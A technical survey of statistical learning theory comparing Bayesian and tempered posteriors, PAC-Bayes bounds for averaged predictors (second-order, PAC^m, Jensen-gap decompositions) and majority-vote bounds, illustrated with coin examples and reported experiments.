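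### Choosing T from data

A learner who wants a guarantee can minimise a bound that holds for all λ at once. For error rates, this always leads to a warm posterior in the sense of Zhu and colleagues. The binary-KL bound and their rule both have Gibbs posteriors as minimisers. If p is the value of the bound, the two data weights are equal at

T = ln[(1 − q)/q] / ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))],

which is above 1 whenever 0 < q < p < ½. In the earlier example with q = 0.2 and p = 0.275, T is 3.3. Minimising this bound therefore cannot reproduce the cold-posterior effect.

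Other methods optimise other quantities:

| Method | What the chosen T minimises |
|---|---|
| Bound valid for all λ | Guaranteed risk of the stochastic predictor |
| SafeBayes | Log loss of individual models when predicting in order, averaged over the posterior |
| Held-out log loss | Log loss of the averaged predictor on data not used for training |
| Squared-error cross-validation | Squared error of the posterior mean on left-out examples |

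In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) show how much these choices can differ. They simulated linear regression with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples and normal noise of variance 1, repeating most settings 1,000 times. In the misspecified version, the model omits an input that adds another 1 to the outcome's variance.

The temperature chosen by leave-one-out log loss then grew roughly in proportion to n. Because the model's noise variance is fixed at 1, only a wide posterior can make its predictive distribution wide enough, and keeping the posterior wide takes a higher temperature as n grows. The higher temperature also biases the estimate. At T = n, with their prior, the posterior mean is only about half the least-squares estimate. A temperature chosen for log loss is therefore a poor one for someone who wants accurate coefficients,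 which is the same conflict as in Grünwald and van Ommen's example. The temperatures chosen by SafeBayes and leave-one-out squared error instead settled near constant values.

When the model was correct, choosing T by leave-one-out log loss was less stable. About half of the large samples gave T = 0, which puts all the weight on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and in the rest T grew roughly as n^0.6. Choosing T by squared error on a single held-out 30% of the data gave a similar split, with or without misspecification. Many temperatures predict almost equally well in this simple model, so the selected T depends on chance differences between samples.

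The methods also gave different values of T on real data, from a survey of the wages of 28,155 men in the United States. Leave-one-out log loss gave T = 0 for all three versions of the model, while SafeBayes usually gave a value close to its minimum of 1.

Ray and colleagues prove results about the posterior when T depends on the data, for models with a fixed number of parameters that satisfy standard smoothness conditions. If T grows more slowly than n, and its random variation around a fixed growth rate becomes negligible, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, with variance proportional to T/n. If T grows as fast as n, the posterior may not approach this distribution, because the prior continues to affect its shape. T has to grow more slowly than √n for the posterior mean to be as accurate as the maximum-likelihood estimate in large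 samples. Zhu and colleagues' best rate for noisy classification is close to this boundary, although they study a different problem.

These guarantees apply to the posterior at the chosen temperature. They do not show that the temperature was a good choice for prediction, and they do not cover neural networks whose size grows with the data.

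## When predictions are averaged: bounds tighter than the one Bayes minimises

Bayes' rule minimises a bound on the average log loss of single models, but Bayesians usually predict by averaging the models' predictions. The bound still holds for this averaged predictor but can be very loose, and the ρ that gives single models the lowest average loss does not always give the best averaged predictor.

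### The Jensen gap

Write p(y|θ) for the probability that model θ gives to an outcome y, and p_ρ(y) for the ρ-average of these probabilities, which is the averaged prediction. (In regression and classification, both also depend on the input.) Since −ln is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

−ln p_ρ(y) ≤ E_ρ[−ln p(y|θ)].

The difference between the two sides is the Jensen gap:

J(y) = E_ρ ln[ p_ρ(y) / p(y|θ) ].

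The gap is zero if all the models in ρ give y the same probability, and it grows as they disagree. It is also a KL divergence. Updating ρ on y by Bayes' rule would give ρ_y(θ) = ρ(θ) p(y|θ) / p_ρ(y), so the ratio inside the logarithm is ρ/ρ_y, and J(y) = KL(ρ‖ρ_y). A large gap therefore means that observing y would change ρ a great deal.

The true risk of the averaged predictor is E_ρ R minus the expected gap. The Bayesian posterior minimises a bound on E_ρ R alone, which is linear in ρ and so is minimised by a point mass on the best single model. The KL term in the bound keeps ρ spread out at first, but its weight is only 1/n, so unless several models tie, the posterior concentrates on one of them as data accumulate and the gap disappears. This does no harm if that model is the true one, but in a misspecified family a mixture may predict better than any single model.

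### A fair coin and two biased models

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner has only two models, which give heads a probability of 0.1 and 0.9. Each model alone loses

½(−ln 0.1 − ln 0.9) = 1.20 nats per toss.

An equal mixture predicts heads with probability 0.5 and loses ln 2 = 0.69, the lowest possible value. The Jensen gap is 0.51 nats.

With equal prior weights, the Bayesian posterior starts at this mixture but moves away from it as tosses are observed. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 model by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so the posterior log odds are 2.2 × (heads − tails). After one toss, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the averaged predictor's expected loss has risen to 0.96. After 100 tosses, heads and tails are equal in only 8% of cases. Otherwise they differ by at least two, which gives odds of at least 81 to 1 and an expected loss of at least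 1.16. A difference of ten is common and gives odds of 3.5 billion to 1. With more data, the posterior tends to concentrate on whichever model happens to fit the tosses better, which makes the predictions worse.

For 52 heads and 48 tails, the quantity that Bayes' rule minimises, E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/n, is 1.167 for the posterior and 1.204 for the equal mixture. Yet on the same data, the equal mixture's averaged prediction has a loss of 0.69 per toss, compared with 1.16 for the posterior's.

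### A bound that rewards disagreement

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, calls E_ρ R a first-order bound on the averaged predictor's risk, and tightens it by keeping part of the Jensen gap. The derivation expands ln p(y|θ) around the averaged prediction:

ln p(y|θ) = ln p_ρ(y) + [p(y|θ) − p_ρ(y)]/p_ρ(y) − [p(y|θ) − p_ρ(y)]²/(2g²),

where g lies between p(y|θ) and p_ρ(y). Averaging over ρ removes the linear term. Let M(y) be the largest probability that any model gives to y. Since g is at most M(y), the gap is at least the variance of p(y|θ) under ρ divided by 2M(y)². This gives the second-order bound:

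risk of the averaged predictor ≤ E_ρ R − V(ρ), where V(ρ) = E_y[ Var_ρ p(y|θ) / (2M(y)²) ].

For the fair coin, E_ρ R is 1.20 whatever the weights are, so the choice of weights depends on V. V is largest at equal weights, where it is 0.16/(2 × 0.81) = 0.099. The bound is then 1.105, which closes about a fifth of the gap.

The next step is to replace the true quantities with ones measured on the training data. The variance contains p_ρ(y)², which is an average over two independent draws θ and θ′ from ρ. The whole expression E_ρ R − V(ρ) is therefore the average of a loss defined on pairs of models, and the usual PAC-Bayes proof applies to pairs. The KL divergence of a pair is 2KL(ρ‖π). For any β > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

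risk of the averaged predictor ≤ E_ρ r − V̂(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ½ ln(1/δ) + ½Ψ₂] / (βn),

where V̂ is V computed on the training data, and Ψ₂ is the logarithm of the exponential moment of the pair losses at a data weight of 2βn. Setting β = 1 gives the same weight on the KL term as Bayes' rule does. A learner then minimises the negative ELBO per example minus V̂(ρ). Like Ψ in the first-order bound, Ψ₂ does not affect the minimiser.

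Masegosa proves that if ρ minimises the ideal second-order bound, E_ρ R − V(ρ), then averaging predictions over ρ does at least as well as the best single model. A point mass on the best model has no variance, so its bound equals that model's risk. The minimum over all ρ can't be higher than this, and the averaged predictor's risk can't be higher than that minimum.

The theorem describes the limit of unlimited data and does not guarantee an improvement. Masegosa leaves open when the inequality is strict. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best mixture gives the 0.9 model a weight of 0.75 and loses 0.61 nats per toss. The second-order bound is still minimised by putting all the weight on the 0.9 model, which loses 0.76 nats per toss, because the difference in risk between the two models outweighs the variance term. With these two models, minimising the bound gives a mixture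 only if the coin's probability of heads is between 0.41 and 0.59.

A sharper version of Jensen's inequality gives a larger variance term. For the 70% coin, the resulting objective puts a weight of about 0.94 on the 0.9 model and gives a loss of 0.69. This objective does better in practice, but Masegosa could not derive a PAC-Bayes bound for it by the same method, so it lacks a comparable guarantee.

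### Results with neural networks

Masegosa first tested the method on linear regression with 100 examples and data much noisier than the model assumed. The test log loss was 13.1 nats for the exact Bayesian posterior, 10.6 with the second-order bound and 7.9 with the sharper one. When the assumed noise level was correct, all three gave about 1.41 nats.

The larger experiments used networks with 20 hidden units, a mean-field posterior and two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. In one task, the network had to predict the lower half of an image from the upper half, under the plainly wrong assumption that the lower pixels are independent given the upper half. On black-and-white CIFAR-10 images, the test loss fell from 297 nats per image with the ELBO to 289 with the second-order bound and 279 with the sharper one.

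The gains in classification were small or absent. On Fashion-MNIST, the losses were 0.360 for the ELBO, 0.361 for the second-order bound and 0.356 for the sharper one. On CIFAR-10, none of the variational methods beat a single fitted network. Masegosa suggests that the prior or the mean-field family was the cause. Another likely reason is that a classifier can output any probabilities over the classes, so its likelihood can be misspecified in fewer ways than one that assumes independent pixels.

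The same bounds apply to an ensemble, a finite set of equally weighted networks. Without the variance term, identical copies of one network can minimise the bound. In the experiments, all members started from the same parameters and saw the same batches, so only the variance term could make them differ. With three members and the sharper bound, the loss on Fashion-MNIST classification fell from 0.424 to 0.348. Making members differ can also increase the loss. On synthetic regression data with a correctly specified model, the ensembles had a loss of about 2.5 nats per example, against 1.4 for a single network.

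### Averaging before taking the logarithm

Instead of approximating the gap by a variance, Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, draw m models from ρ, average their probabilities and take the logarithm of the average. The expected loss of such a group lies between the two sides of Jensen's inequality:

−ln p_ρ(y) ≤ E[ −ln (1/m) Σⱼ p(y|θⱼ) ] ≤ E_ρ[−ln p(y|θ)].

The expected loss from averaging the predictions of m sampled models equals the average loss of single models when m = 1, and approaches the loss of the predictor averaged over all models as m grows. For the fair coin with equal weights, it is 1.20 for m = 1, 0.95 for m = 2, 0.80 for m = 4 and 0.69 in the limit.

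The proof treats the m draws as one compound parameter with prior πᵐ and posterior ρᵐ, whose KL divergence is m KL(ρ‖π). With a data weight of βmn, the factor m cancels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

risk of the averaged predictor ≤ (average training loss of groups of m) + KL(ρ‖π)/(βn) + ln(1/δ)/(βmn) + ψ.

The first two terms are the PAC^m objective, which equals the negative ELBO per example when m = β = 1. Implementing it takes only a small change to ordinary variational inference code, which now computes the log of the average likelihood over several draws instead of the average of their log likelihoods.

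The slack ψ does not depend on ρ, but it does depend on m. If every model's log loss is sub-Gaussian with variance factor at most s², Morningstar and colleagues show that

ψ ≤ ½s²βm + (1 + 1/(βm)) ln m.

With s = β = 1, this limit is 0.5 nats for m = 1 and 7.5 for m = 10, and it does not shrink as n grows. Morningstar and colleagues therefore don't recommend a very large m and describe m > 1 as a stopgap for misspecified models.

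Their toy example shows how large the gain can be. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean. The data come from a mixture of two normal distributions, with weights of 30% and 70%, standard deviations of 2 and means 8 apart. From five observations, the ELBO gives a single narrow peak whose KL divergence from the truth is 9.6 bits. The PAC^m objective in the limit of large m gives two peaks and a divergence of 0.38 bits. With unlimited data, the Bayesian prediction would have a divergence of 10.0 bits, worse than with five observations, while the predictive objective would reach zero because some mixture of the models equals the truth. The example is unusual in how wrong the model is and in having a true distribution that is exactly a mixture of the available models.

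Three regression experiments with 10,000 examples each gave similar results. The table shows the KL divergence of the learned predictions from the truth.

| What the model got wrong | ELBO | Sharper second-order bound | PAC^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level too low | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise constant instead of varying | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| One peak instead of two | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

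When Morningstar and colleagues replaced the normal posterior in the last experiment with a more flexible mixture of normals, the ELBO's divergence barely changed, at 14.19. On images with the lower half missing, PAC^m improved as m increased, but the gains levelled off or reversed once m approached the batch size. They suggest growing slack and noisier gradients as possible causes. The slack cannot directly cause this because it doesn't enter the training objective, but noisier gradients could.

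For 52 heads and 48 tails, we can compute what each objective chooses with β = 1 and what the fair coin then costs:

| Objective | Weight on the 0.9 model | Predicted probability of heads | True log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 0.9998 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Second-order | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| PAC^m, m = 2 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| PAC^m, m → ∞ | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

### What the ELBO charges for spread

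An exact identity separates the part of the ELBO that rewards prediction from the part that prevents spread. Procházka (2026), in *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors*, writes it as

−ELBO = Σᵢ −ln p_ρ(yᵢ) + KL(ρ‖π) + Σᵢ J(yᵢ).

The negative ELBO has three terms: the averaged predictor's log loss on the training data, the KL divergence from the prior, and the sum of the Jensen gaps, which Procházka calls the binding. For the equal mixture and 100 tosses, these are 69.3, 0 and 51.1 nats, for a total of 120.4. Without the binding, the negative ELBO equals n times the PAC^m objective with β = 1, in the limit of large m.

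Procházka studies networks in which only the last layer's weights are random, so that the output f for each input is normally distributed with variance v. Let ℓ be the log likelihood of y as a function of f, with derivatives ℓ′ and ℓ″. A small increase in v changes the predictive log loss at the rate −½(ℓ″ + ℓ′²) and the binding at the rate ½ℓ′². The ELBO includes the sum of these two terms, so the ℓ′² parts cancel and leave a rate of −½ℓ″.

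In regression with normal noise of variance σ², ℓ′ is the residual y − f divided by σ², and ℓ″ is −1/σ². With σ = 1 and a residual of 3, the predictive loss falls at a rate of 4 per unit of posterior variance in f, which strongly favours a wider prediction. The Jensen gap adds 4.5, so the expected loss in the ELBO rises at a rate of 0.5, as it would with a residual of zero. Given the mean and the noise level, a posterior trained with the ELBO therefore sets its variance without regard to the size of the residuals. This variance measures how well the data determine the weights, so it shrinks as n grows and can't represent noise that the likelihood leaves out.

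The cost of this restriction depends on what the likelihood can absorb by itself. A normal likelihood with a learned noise level already matches the average residual variance, and only the variation between inputs is lost. If V(x) is the true residual variance at input x and the last layer can represent it, the cost with plenty of data is

½(ln E[V] − E[ln V]).

If half of the inputs have variance 1 and half have variance 9, this is 0.26 nats. A Poisson model of counts has no parameter for extra variance, because its variance always equals its mean. If the counts are overdispersed, meaning they vary more than this, all of the excess variance that the last layer could have represented adds to the model's loss.

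Procházka measured how much worse predictions were under the Bayesian objective than under one that trains for prediction, changing only the objective for the variance and holding the network's features and mean predictions fixed. The median gap was 0.23 nats per example on eight standard regression datasets and 0.16 on five larger ones. For overdispersed counts, it was 2 to 10 nats on four datasets, two of them simulated, and 48 on the number of times people shared news articles. It was within 0.01 nats of zero on datasets that a Poisson model fits. Approximate inference doesn't explain the gap, because on the two simulated datasets, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior also predicted 12 and 5 nats worse than the distribution trained for prediction.

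These figures overstate what a practitioner would usually lose. ELBO training that stopped early, when validation loss began to rise, lost at most 2.1 nats on random splits of the count data. A better likelihood helps more than early stopping. A negative binomial model, which has a parameter for extra variance, reduced the amount lost on three of the datasets from between 2 and 9 nats to between 0.01 and 0.05. Procházka therefore recommends changing the likelihood first when the data are counts.

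A quick check can show in advance whether the disadvantage will be substantial. The check fits an ordinary Poisson predictor and computes the ratio of its squared errors on held-out examples to the predicted means. If the ratio averages at least 1.35 and passes a significance test, the check predicts a substantial disadvantage. It was right on 24 of the 25 datasets with a clear outcome. Always predicting a substantial disadvantage would have been right on 18, so the evidence that the check can distinguish the two outcomes comes from the other seven, six of which it classified correctly. Procházka calls the validation exploratory.

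### When Bayes' rule predicts best

These results are consistent with the classical optimality of Bayesian prediction. Suppose that θ is drawn from the prior π and that the data come from model θ. Given the training data, the next outcome then has distribution p_G, where G is the Bayesian posterior. The expected log loss of any forecast g is the entropy of p_G plus KL(p_G‖g), which is lowest when g = p_G, so no learner can do better on average.

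The coin models illustrate this if someone picks one of two coins at random, with heads probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and tosses only that coin. After one head, the Bayesian predicts another with probability 0.82 and has an expected loss of 0.47 nats. The PAC^m objective in the limit of large m gives a prediction of 0.71 and an expected loss of 0.51. Using the 0.9 model alone gives an expected loss of 0.50.

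This argument requires both the model and the prior to be right. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) accept that Bayes is optimal when the model is correct, but argue that scientists rarely have a correct model. Their posterior minimises the averaged predictor's log loss plus KL(ρ‖π)/n, which is the PAC^m objective with unlimited m and β = 1. They also extend this objective to other ways of scoring forecasts. They prove that the posterior converges to the best available average of models, and to a single model only if that model is correct. They also state that its predictions dominate those of Bayes in finite samples, but the calculation with one head shows that this cannot be true when the model and the prior are both right.

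A Bayesian can respond by enlarging the model. In the original model of the fair-coin example, one coin produced every toss, which is why the posterior went wrong. In the larger model, one of the two biased coins is chosen afresh for each toss, and the 0.9 coin is chosen with unknown probability w. With a uniform prior on w, the ordinary Bayesian posterior concentrates near w = ½ and gives correct predictions. For a neural network, the corresponding step would be to put a prior on distributions over weights, which is much harder to compute with.

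West (2026), in *Bayesian Analysis Unqualified*, argues more broadly that methods of this kind don't require departing from Bayesian analysis. He considers a decision-maker who sets a target for expected utility and chooses, among all distributions that reach it, the one closest to the prior in KL divergence. The solution multiplies the prior by exp(τ × utility), where τ is set to meet the target. With the log likelihood as the utility, this is a tempered posterior. West also argues that important special cases of McLatchie and colleagues' method follow from a conventional Bayesian model. The disagreement is partly about what counts as Bayesian. Either way, someone still has to choose a larger model or a different utility, because applying Bayes' rule to the original model gives the original predictions.

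### What the alternatives give up

A wide Bayesian posterior over θ means that the data are not enough to determine which value is best. A distribution trained for prediction may instead be wide because predicting well requires more than one value. In the fair-coin example, it keeps about half its weight on each of the two models, however many tosses it is trained on. McLatchie and colleagues interpret the weight on a parameter as reflecting the share of the data that this parameter describes best. They consider this kind of uncertainty more honest in a misspecified model, where more data of the same sort shouldn't make anyone more certain. *Predictive variational inference* (2024) uses the difference between the distribution trained for prediction and the exact Bayesian posterior as a sign of misspecification.

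The two kinds of spread differ even when the model is correct. Suppose the coin does have a heads probability of 0.9 and shows 90 heads in 100 tosses. Bayes gives the 0.1 model a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁶, while McLatchie and colleagues' objective gives it 0.7%. The predictions are nearly identical, but the 0.7% would badly mislead someone who wanted to know which coin it was.

Procházka found that the variance of a Bayesian last layer can be used to detect inputs unlike the training data. It scored between 0.88 and 0.95 at this task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training for prediction, the variance scored only 0.58 to 0.74. Computing a separate Bayesian posterior on the same features brought the score back to between 0.75 and 0.96, so one network can both make predictions and detect unfamiliar inputs if the two tasks can use separate covariance matrices.

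Updating also becomes harder. Bayes' rule incorporates a new observation by reweighting the current posterior, but McLatchie and colleagues' posterior has no such rule, because the value of one model depends on which others are in the mixture. It has no explicit density either. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation whose density can be evaluated at any point, as an alternative to simulating many interacting particles.

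A lower training objective does not guarantee a tighter bound, because the slack differs between bounds. For the equal mixture and a fair coin, Hoeffding's lemma limits the slack to at most βC²/8 for the first-order bound, βC²/4 for the second-order bound and βmC²/8 for PAC^m, where C is the range of the losses. C is 2.20 for the log losses and 2.69 for the second-order bound's pair losses. With enough tosses to make the confidence term negligible, the bounds are as follows.

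| Bound | Objective | Slack at β = 1 | Bound at β = 1 | Bound at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.81 | 1.23 |
| Second-order | 1.11 | 1.81 | 2.92 | 1.20 |
| PAC^m, m = 2 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 2.16 | 1.01 |
| PAC^m, m = 4 | 0.80 | 2.41 | 3.21 | 0.92 |

At the weight that Bayes' rule uses, the first-order bound has the highest objective and gives the best guarantee. With β = 0.05 the order reverses, and the newer bounds give tighter guarantees for the averaged predictor. A small β gives the KL term more weight, which has no effect here because the equal mixture is also the prior, so the KL divergence is zero. For a neural network with a KL divergence of thousands of nats, the extra weight could loosen the bound more than averaging tightens it. The neural-network experiments above used unbounded log losses or left out the slack, so their results are evidence about prediction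 but not guaranteed bounds.

*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) takes a different approach for a finite set of models. It starts from a bound on the average loss of single models, then bounds the difference between the Jensen gap on the training data and the gap on new data. If every model's log loss is sub-Gaussian, so is the gap, and the averaged predictor's training loss can replace the average loss in the bound. This replacement adds a term that shrinks like 1/√n and variance constants that the learner has to know or assume. If the weights depend on the data, the bound on the difference between the gaps also has to hold for all weights at once.

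### Majority votes

Error rates have a similar problem, although averaging no longer guarantees an improvement. Let W be the share of ρ's weight on classifiers that misclassify a given input. The majority vote can err only if W ≥ ½, or equivalently 2W ≥ 1. The average of W over inputs is the stochastic predictor's error rate, so the vote's error rate is at most twice that. Doubling any PAC-Bayes bound for the stochastic predictor therefore gives a bound for the vote.

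The factor-of-two bound does not account for whether classifiers make the same mistakes. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) uses the square of W instead. If W is at least ½, then 4W² is at least 1, so the vote's error is at most four times the average of W². That average is the tandem loss, the probability that two classifiers drawn independently from ρ both err on the same input. An older alternative, the C-bound, bounds the vote's error by (T − L²)/(T − L + ¼), where T is the tandem loss and L is the average error, provided that L is below ½.

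| Classifiers, equally weighted | True error of the vote | 2 × average error | 4 × tandem loss | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, each wrong on a different third of inputs | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Two wrong on the same 40%, one perfect | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Very many, each wrong on 20% independently | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

With two classes, the tandem bound is tighter than the doubled error when two random classifiers disagree more often than a single random classifier errs. If all the classifiers make the same predictions, the tandem bound can be up to twice as large as the doubled error. The C-bound is never looser than the tandem bound when both use the true quantities, but its denominator makes it hard to estimate from data and to minimise.

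To compute the tandem bound from data, we can put the training tandem loss into Thiemann's bound or the binary-KL bound and replace KL(ρ‖π) with 2KL(ρ‖π), as for pairs of models under log loss. With two classes, the tandem loss equals the average error minus half the disagreement rate, which can be measured without labels. But a high disagreement rate takes many examples to estimate precisely. As a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues expect unlabelled data to help only if the number of unlabelled examples exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones.

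The bounds were tested on random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees trained on random resamples of the data. Each tree can be checked on the examples missing from its own sample, about 37% of the data, but a pair of trees can be checked only on those missing from both samples, about 14%. Partly for this reason, the doubled-error bound was the tightest for equally weighted forests of 100 trees on most of the 16 datasets, and the tandem bound was the tightest on only five. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) returns to the inequality behind the C-bound and looks for a form of it that a learner can estimate and minimise. In the experiments of *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, refined bounds of this type were competitive with the tandem bound and sometimes tighter.

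The ranking changed when Masegosa and colleagues used the bounds to choose the trees' weights. Minimising the doubled error put nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees, and the vote's test error rose considerably on every dataset. Minimising the tandem bound kept the weight spread over many trees, and the test error typically stayed about the same as with equal weights, though it fell on some datasets.
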